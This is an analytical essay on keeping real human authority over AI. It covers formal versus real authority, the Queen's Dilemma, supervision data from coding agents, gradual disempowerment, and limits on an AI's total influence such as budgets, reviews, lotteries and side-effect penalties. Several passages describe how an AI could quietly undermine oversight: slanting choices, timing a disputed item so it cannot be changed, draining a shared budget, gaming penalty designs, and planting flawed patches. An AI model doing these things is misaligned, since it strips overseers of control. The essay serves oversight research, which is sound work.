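### Losing the skill to judge

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that monitoring and intervening become harder as automation improves. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators who had once controlled the process by hand now watched a computer do it.

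Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for months is out of practice when the computer fails. Operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, which is when they need the most skill. Watching is also difficult, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch for rare events effectively for more than about half an hour.

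Bainbridge argued that if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster or better than people, the operator can't check its decisions one by one and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. That judgement comes from having done the work. She warned that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

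Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a loss among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the examinations they still performed without AI. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

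People can judge some work without being able to do it. A city council can tell whether a bridge carries traffic even if none of its members can design one. But if the tram report is slanted, nothing will visibly fail. An editor who has written fifty such reports knows how much the choice of comparison city can hide, while a successor who has only commissioned them may not think to check that choice.

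Bainbridge recommended that operators practice, either by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. She noted that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The owners of these systems will also find it hardest to see why they should pay for that training.

### Formal and real authority

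In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled mathematically how someone can keep the right to decide while another person does most of the deciding. They called the right to decide "formal authority" and actual influence over the decision "real authority."

In their model, a principal, such as an employer, has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent who works for her may propose one. At least one project would be a disaster, and nobody can tell the projects apart without studying them. The principal learns which is which with probability E, and the agent with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the agent's proposal, because their interests overlap enough to make it better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they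 do nothing.

For a busy editor with E = 0.2 and a capable AI with e = 0.9, the probabilities are:

| Who is informed | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The editor | E = 0.2 | She makes her own choice |
| Only the AI | (1 − E)e = 0.72 | She approves the AI's proposal |
| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) = 0.08 | Nothing happens |

The editor has all the formal authority, but the AI's proposal decides the matter 72% of the time. She would have to be informed at least 45% of the time to bring that below half.

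The model also explains why she may not bother. Let B be what her favourite project is worth to her, and let α be the share of B that she gets, on average, from the AI's favourite. Before counting the effort of studying, she can expect:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Each increase in E is therefore worth B(1 − eα) times that increase. The multiplier is 0.75B with a poor assistant (e = α = 0.5) and 0.19B with a good one (e = α = 0.9). The better assistant reduces the editor's benefit from studying the question herself by three-quarters, so even a conscientious editor has reason to spend the time on something else.

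This is harmless if α really is 0.9. Aghion and Tirole assumed that the principal knows how far the agent's interests match her own, but an editor may infer it from hundreds of details the AI chose well, which are weak evidence of how it would handle a more important question. And if the AI might have bad aims, its favourite project could be the disastrous one, so an uninformed editor should reject every proposal. Her right to refuse protects her from such an AI only if she knows enough to use it.

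The model also overstates her control by treating her knowledge as independent of the agent's. If her knowledge comes from the same AI's briefing in half of the cases where she feels informed, the AI influences 82% of decisions. If the AI gives her three outlines and all of them give the bus a single paragraph, her choice can't affect how much space the bus gets.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) calls the result "decision-handoff". Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, compares it to a child king trusting a vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind rather than the king's. One reader suggested adding "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes every decision personally but bases each one on an AI's briefings.

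Kokotajlo separates this from "trust-handoff", in which people give AIs enough power to seriously harm them and rely on the AIs not to do so. A trustworthy AI could still be a bad choice of decision-maker. For example, a charity's board might appoint a director who never lies and would resign at once if asked, but who leads the charity in a direction the board never wanted.

### The Queen's Dilemma

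A thought experiment called the Queen's Dilemma describes how an AI without bad aims could reduce a person's authority to a formality. An AI plays chess as White against a team of a person and a second AI. Before each of the team's moves, the person rolls a die. On a six, the person may move the queen or pass. On any other roll, the AI partner moves any piece it chooses, including the queen. The die represents the AI's greater speed, and in a game of sixty moves the person gets about ten turns.

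The person tells the partner to put winning above everything else. If the person is a much weaker player, their turns tend to hurt the team, so the partner will win more often if it arranges the pieces to leave the queen few moves that matter. The person can still make any legal queen move, but the partner decides, through its own moves, how much that choice matters. In hand-and-brain chess, by contrast, the brain's choice binds the hand on every move.

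One objection is that the person gave the wrong instruction. Someone who rolls the die and thinks about the queen presumably wants to play, not only to win, so an AI that fully shared the person's goals would leave them some control even if that meant losing a few games. This is a good reply to the claim that even a perfectly aligned AI would take control away from people. It is less reassuring about real systems, because developers train them on results they can measure, and few have a measure of how much control the customer kept.

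Another objection is that the person can threaten to make terrible queen moves unless the partner gives them a real say. The partner would then have to negotiate or shut the queen out completely. Shutting it out would in effect leave the team playing without its strongest piece. But the partner can do better by exchanging queens. This keeps the two sides level, leaves the person with nothing to move, and looks like the exchanges that are common in ordinary games.

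Something similar could happen with the tram report. If the AI leaves the disputed passenger forecast until the morning of the deadline, the editor can still change it, but only by missing the council meeting. An AI rewarded for finishing reports on time might learn to work in that order without intending to limit her choices.

Some people also doubt that humans should keep control forever once they have good evidence that an AI shares their values. Their doubt is a reason to hand over the coarse choices deliberately, after looking at the evidence, but the queen's owner in the thought experiment never decides to give up the queen.

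### How people supervise agents now

Some of the best figures on everyday supervision come from programmers who use Claude Code. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

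Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking each action in advance as beginners do. That is closer to what Sheridan's supervisor does than approving every command would be, and it is evidence against the idea that people simply stop paying attention.

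The content of these exchanges is less encouraging. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. When the agent stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). The user then makes a coarse choice, but from options the agent proposed.

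People were also less involved in more complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. These figures are rough because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and can't see checks that happen outside its own systems.

Users seem to take plans more seriously than details. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that people save their attention for the coarse choices, which favors restricting AI to the fine-grained ones, but it doesn't show that they reject the right plans.

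Most commands are safe, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. To test whether people were reading the commands, the company hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after fifty or more requests. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E started low and fell by more than two-thirds within a session.

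An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most requests for permission with the automated check. But the gap between the testers and the automated check is too large for the test's design alone to explain.

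In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent evidence that it stops attackers who hide instructions in what the agent reads. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

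Kokotajlo expects a similar mismatch on a larger scale. He thinks powerful people will probably give AIs the means to do great harm too early, and then keep a "human in the loop" long after that person has begun to mostly slow things down. A tired programmer approving an AI's commands on a computer full of passwords is a small example of both mistakes.

Supervision by AI companies' own staff matters more than most, because these companies use agents to help develop more AI. According to the technology news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but people remain involved. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its staff still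 set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

These statements are mainly about formal authority. A person who chose the whole approach and a person who corrected one line could both count towards the 88%. To measure real authority, a company could ask its managers what they would do before showing them the AI's recommendation, then check whether the final decision was closer to their first answer or to the AI's. Some movement towards the AI would be healthy, since good advice should change minds. But if the managers' first answers stopped predicting the final decisions, the company would be in the position of the child king.

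### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry to whole societies, arguing that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. Each time an institution replaces a person with a cheaper and better AI, it needs people a little less. Each replacement may make sense for whoever makes it, and competitors will overtake those who hold back.

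Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil. Such governments depend less on taxes, so they have less reason to listen to their citizens. The effects can also spread from one part of society to another, for example when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law.

The argument applies to giving AI fine-grained choices, because people who make only those choices can have power through them. A soldier ordered to clear a square doesn't choose the policy, but a government that knows its soldiers may refuse to fire has to consider that before giving the order. A clerk who processes benefit claims can tell a journalist that the rules are producing absurd results. If AI takes over these choices and always obeys, whoever makes the coarse choices gains power and everyone else loses it. People would still make the coarse choices, but the number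 of people making them might be very small.

Critics reply that if AIs do what their users want, ordinary people will have capable AIs too. These AIs could warn people that a new law would weaken their position, and help them organise against it. People would also still have votes and property, and it isn't obvious why they would let their influence shrink for years without using either to resist.

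Kulveit and colleagues answer that people can see a problem without being able to stop it. Ithaca's travellers, for example, could all see the trains emptying. A company that keeps people involved in its decisions while its rivals do not may go out of business. Laws can solve this kind of problem by binding every company at once, so the critics' case is strongest while legislators still depend on voters and get their information from more than one kind of source. It weakens if people wait to act until those conditions no longer hold.

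### How far the comparison with firms and states holds

Defenders of restricted authority can point out that owners, ministers and generals have always left the details to others, and many have kept their organisations on course. A reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* observed that shareholders and boards spend little time overseeing most companies. The employees could destroy the company if they all decided to, but their incentives against it are so strong that the reader found it misleading to say that the owners have "handed off trust".

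The record is more mixed than this suggests. The mayors of the palace governed on behalf of the Merovingian kings of the Franks for generations, until one of them, Pepin the Short, took the crown in 751. The FAA had formal authority over the MCAS software on the 737 MAX, but knew so little about it that its E was very low.

When delegation works, the people at the top usually have ways to learn what is happening without asking the person they delegated to. A board hears from auditors, customers, competitors and disgruntled staff. People overseeing an AI have similar sources if it works among people and rival systems, but not if the same model writes the accounts, audits them and summarises the complaints.

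Employees also want different things. A plot to redirect a company needs many people to join and keep quiet, and any of them might refuse or talk. Copies of one AI model may all lean the same way without any plot. Even different models can lean the same way, as they did in Röttger and colleagues' writing experiment.

A yearly review works when a department can make only limited changes in a year. If an AI can do a year's work in a week, the board needs to review its work more often or otherwise limit how much can change between reviews. Most senior managers have also done junior work. If AI does all the junior work, then within a generation companies will have managers of the kind Bainbridge warned about, who never learned to do the work they supervise.

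In some respects, though, an AI is easier to oversee than an employee. A company can record everything an AI does, restart it from an earlier point, give the same task to a competitor's model, or run a hundred copies under different instructions and compare the results. These methods raise E at little cost if somebody uses them and can understand what they reveal.

As a simpler first step, before she opens the AI's three outlines, the editor could spend ten minutes writing down the questions she thinks the council needs answered. If she had written "why not more buses?", she would notice that none of the outlines covers that question.

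## Limits on the total instead of the step

The editor's list of questions protects the council only if she keeps writing one, even on busy mornings. A limit on the total can work without that habit. There are several ways to set such a limit, and each depends on measuring something.

### A budget that every choice draws on

The best-understood budgets protect privacy. Each statistic a hospital publishes reveals a little about its patients, and someone who combines enough statistics may work out who has which disease. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to every statistic. If a statistic has a privacy loss of ε, adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so one statistic reveals very little about any patient.

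Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining answers, "the parameters just add up", as *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) puts it. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total loss of ε = 10, and the factor rises to about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. A tighter rule, advanced composition, accepts a small extra probability δ′ that the guarantee fails. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the total for k answers as:

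ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001, the first term is 4.80 and the second 1.05, so the total is about 5.9 and the factor about 350.

The total is lower because the noise makes some answers reveal less than the maximum, and the losses partly cancel, as the effects of careless edits do. A hostile questioner cannot bias that noise, because the hospital's own software adds it. An AI with bad aims, however, chooses its own edits, so their effects need not cancel, and a budget meant to contain it has to add them up in full, as basic composition does.

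The AI also chooses each action after seeing the results of the last one, so nobody can fix in advance how much of the total each step will use. Privacy researchers have solved this part of the problem. A privacy filter stops answering questions before the total privacy loss exceeds a set limit, and a privacy odometer keeps a running bound on the loss so far. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives filters that match advanced composition even when each question and its ε depend on earlier answers.

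The harder part is measuring how much each choice adds to the total. The hospital knows how much privacy an answer gives up because it decides how much noise to add. Nobody knows how much slant comparing the city with Nantes adds. Counting every choice equally is a poor substitute, for a reason that *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives for web advertising. Most requests there use up no privacy, so a tight cap on their number blocks harmless requests, while a loose one still allows an attacker many harmful ones.

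### Resets and copies

*Big Bird* concerns Attribution, a planned web standard that would let advertisers measure whether their adverts lead to purchases without tracking individuals. Each browser divides its user's activity into periods, such as weeks, and gives each period its own privacy budget. The privacy guarantee covers each week separately, so a habit that lasts all year may be exposed through 52 budgets.

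An AI with a weekly budget can likewise do 52 times as much in a year as the budget allows in a week. Renewing the budget is safe only if someone has undone the earlier changes, or has looked at where they led and accepted the result. A person should decide whether to renew it, and nothing the AI can trigger should renew it automatically. On the 737 MAX, every use of the pilot's trim switch renewed MCAS's allowance.

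If a company runs a thousand copies of an AI and gives each a budget, together they can do a thousand times what one budget allows. Tholoniat and colleagues proved that separate budgets can fail even for advertisers that do not collude. Suppose a news site decides whether to show a reader an ad for shoes or hats based on what both sellers have already measured. The reader's later behaviour then reflects both sets of measurements, and the shoe seller may learn more from it than its own budget should permit. In the worst case, the excess grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. Copies of an AI that build on one another's drafts could pass on slant in a similar way.

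A single shared budget covers these indirect effects, but one user can use it all up. Tholoniat and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious site sends a visitor through a series of fake domains, each with its own allowance. If the shared budget is 4 and each domain may use 0.5, eight domains exhaust it in one visit, and honest advertisers then receive empty reports. A hostile copy of an AI could similarly use up the shared budget on trivial edits, so that the monitor refuses an urgent correction.

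Their remedy gives each site a quota and limits how many new domains can receive a quota after a single user action, such as a click. Two or three should be enough for ordinary browsing. An attacker can register more domains cheaply, but getting real people to click is harder. The draft standard has adopted this method. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to tie spending to the tasks people have assigned, because an agent may be able to start more copies of itself.

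### Reviews while the damage is still reversible

People can instead let the AI work for a while, compare the result with the plan, and undo whatever has gone wrong. Suppose the AI makes n choices a day, each of which can move the outcome by at most e, and people correct its work every d days. In the worst case every choice pushes the same way, so the outcome moves by n × e × d between corrections. If R is the largest change that people can still undo, they need:

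n × e × d < R

The interval d must therefore be shorter than R/(ne).

Suppose an AI adjusts a reservoir's valves 200 times a day, and each adjustment can leave the water at most 1 mm lower than planned. The level could then fall another 20 cm below the plan each day. If the water company can make up a shortfall of at most two metres before the dry season, it has to correct the level at least every ten days. If a check takes two days and the AI keeps working meanwhile, the company has to start one within eight days of the last correction.

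An AI that works ten times as fast could use up the two metres in a day. A check that takes two days would then finish too late, however often the company started one, so the company would have to pause the AI during checks or cap the number of adjustments.

A good record gives the company little reason to lengthen the interval. If the AI's errors were random, it would typically need four million adjustments, or about 55 years, to drift by two metres, so the company could watch a careless AI for a decade and learn almost nothing about how much damage a hostile one could do in a fortnight.

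The rule also fails if people overestimate R. If an agent emails a password to a stranger, nobody can reverse it, so R is zero for that kind of action and no interval is short enough. Incomplete corrections also reduce the margin. If the company restores only 90% of a two-metre shortfall, the next interval starts 20 cm down and the AI can reach the limit a day sooner.

### Drawing lots

People can also take the final choice away from the AI. Someone lists several options, people rate them, and a random number generator picks among those they rate as equal. As long as the AI cannot influence the draw, it cannot favour one side by choosing. If each draw is equally likely to help the tram or the bus, three hundred draws will typically slant the report by about 17e, the same as careless edits would.

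Choosing at random prevents the AI from leaning one way, even in choices that no auditor could score, such as whether to compare the city with Nantes or Sheffield. People only have to judge whether they would be content with either.

This protection disappears if the AI writes the list, because it can offer three cities whose trams all did well. The list has to come from someone else, or from a rule such as "every city of similar size that has opened a tram line since 2000". Redraws are also dangerous, because if the AI can find an excuse to reject the first result, its chance of getting the option it wants rises from 50% to 75%.

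Slants also cancel less when choices have to match. For example, a report cannot sensibly compare the city with Nantes on one page and Sheffield on the next. If the three hundred choices fall into three groups of a hundred, and one draw settles every choice in a group, the typical slant rises from 17e to about 173e.

The drawback is that the AI's judgement no longer affects the choices settled by lot, even when it knows that one city's figures are unreliable. People could let it explain and then rate the options again, but an AI that favours the tram could produce an explanation whenever that would help the tram. Drawing lots also leaves the spread of outcomes as wide as before, so it is unsuitable when one of the options is a medicine label with the wrong dose.

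### Penalties for side effects

Another approach penalizes an AI for changing things that its task does not require changing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes a penalty for an agent that makes situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because the agent cannot restore it later, while moving the vase brings a small one.

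Attainable utility preservation, the subject of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Designers choose N of these auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best score the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in situation s, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is:

|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, a₀)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, a₀)|

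The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it does not need.

The penalty's effect depends on what designers compare the agent's action with. If they use the state of the world when the agent started, the penalty also counts changes that other people make, so an AI editing the tram report could lower its penalty by blocking a colleague's update to the cost estimate. If they use the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent can lower its penalty by undoing its own good work, for example by correcting a wrong figure and later restoring the error.

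Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes both incentives. But the comparison then includes everything the agent has already changed, so making a large change slowly can reduce the total penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a common version that divides the penalty by the total of the scores the agent could reach after doing nothing. Suppose an agent raises that total by 1% in each of 300 steps. It ends up with almost 20 times its original ability, and its penalties of 0.01 per step add up to 3. Gaining the same ability in a single step would have incurred a penalty of 18.8.

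Dividing by the agent's original ability instead would give both routes a penalty of 18.8. Even then, the agent will keep going as long as the reward for each step exceeds its penalty.

Doing nothing can also be a bad standard for comparison once something is under way. When a car is moving fast, doing nothing may crash it, so the agent gets no penalty for a crash. The 2018 paper suggests comparing with a sensible default instead, such as following the road, but notes that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task.

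Overman and Bayati recently applied a penalty to language models, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker AI overseers. They raised λ after each harmful choice and lowered it after each safe one. In their main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 programming problems, and the most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a planted security flaw. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the patches. The penalty measured how far each patch's scores were from those of the least thorough patch, which never had a planted flaw.

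| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, aiming for 5% flawed | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, aiming for 20% flawed | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker models kept the stronger one close to the target, but this removed most of its usefulness. The loss was much smaller in a text adventure game, where a penalty cut avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear drop in the game score.

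However, this method limits the rate of harmful choices. At a 5% target, 10,000 patches would include about 500 flawed ones, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method does not suit very rare catastrophes. It also requires finding out which choices were harmful. The researchers knew because they had planted the flaws, but a real company might find out months later or never. They prove that if this information always arrives within D decisions, the delay adds at most D to their limit on the total number of harmful choices. The review rule follows the same logic, since the extra harm depends on how much the AI can do before anyone finds out.

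*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents asked one another for favours, some of which could harm an absent team. Penalising harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of those risky favours, but also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier favours had caused seemed to work better, because agents could keep helping in a safer way.

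### Cooling data centres

Google's data centres provided an early working example of an AI making thousands of small choices within limits that people set. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended cooling settings for operators to carry out. The operators found this too laborious, so the AI took over the controls. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how this worked. Every five minutes the AI read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and chose the one that would use the least energy within the operators' limits. A local system checked the action again before carrying it out. Operators could end AI control at any time and return to the ordinary rules.

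The energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. The engineers had kept the AI within a narrow range, accepting smaller savings for more safety, and planned to widen the range later.

These limits apply to the building's state, as in Simplex. If a hundred small adjustments overheat a room, a thermometer shows their combined effect, so no one has to add them up.

A later project with the building-services company Trane shows how much work it takes to set such limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but struggled to list every such situation beforehand. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted,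 leaving the AI with no permitted action. The sensors also drifted out of calibration, so even a well-chosen limit could be wrong in practice.

Luo and colleagues did not let the AI choose the order in which chillers (the machines that cool the water) switched on and off. This was because the plant had to share running time fairly among the chillers over several weeks, while most of the AI's actions needed only 5 to 15 minutes of foresight.

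In 2024, operators of a commercial data centre in China let an AI control four of the eleven cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported energy savings of 14% to 21% over 2,000 hours without breaching the limits. On a small test system, two other methods used less energy but let the air get too warm.

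*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes this kind of learned control in full-scale data centres as in its early stages, though companies are expanding it. Jim Gao, one of the engineers behind Google's system, co-founded Phaidra, which makes AI for industrial cooling. In March 2026 Phaidra announced it was extending its agents across the liquid-cooled data centres of CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. The agents respond to heat in under ten seconds, compared with three to five minutes for ordinary controllers, and cut temperature spikes by at least 75%. Phaidra says this lets operators run their cooling water warmer and use the saved power for computing.

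Warmer water also leaves less time to step in if the agent fails. In the review rule, R shrinks just as the number of choices per day grows. Other operators want only advice. That October, Salivio (2026) reported in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that another company, Aligned, would use a Phaidra product that can read its systems but not control them.

### Effects that nobody measures

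Limits on the total suit cooling because the main danger can be measured as a temperature. But such limits cover only effects that someone has thought to measure, and an AI rewarded for something else may shift its side effects to those that nobody measures. If a budget doesn't count the choice of comparison city, the AI can make any number of slanted comparisons. A review that checks only the figures in the tram report will miss a slanted summary.

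Overman and Bayati quantify this problem for penalties. Suppose a choice can be worth at most B more to the AI than the safe default, and every harmful choice has a penalty of at least κ. Setting λ to B/κ then blocks them all. If κ is 0.5, λ has to be 2B. If the overseers barely notice the harm and κ is 0.01, λ has to be 100B, which will also block many harmless choices. If they score a harmful choice exactly like the safe default, κ is zero and no value of λ is high enough.

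*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that attainable utility preservation avoided side effects in simple simulated worlds, even when researchers picked the auxiliary goals at random and didn't specify what counted as a side effect. But those goals could refer only to things the simulation represented, which its designers had chosen. If a description of the tram report records word counts and figures but not which cities the AI considered and rejected, no goal based on that description can depend on which cities were rejected.

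Drawing lots is a partial exception, since it prevents a lean even in effects that nobody has noticed, provided the list of options is fair. The building managers' experience suggests another partial remedy, which is to inspect whole situations and add a limit each time a gap appears. People who cannot list every unacceptable outcome may still recognise one when they see it. That worked for cooling, where a room could be slightly too warm for an hour without much harm. But the council might discover what its report left out only after the city had built the tram.
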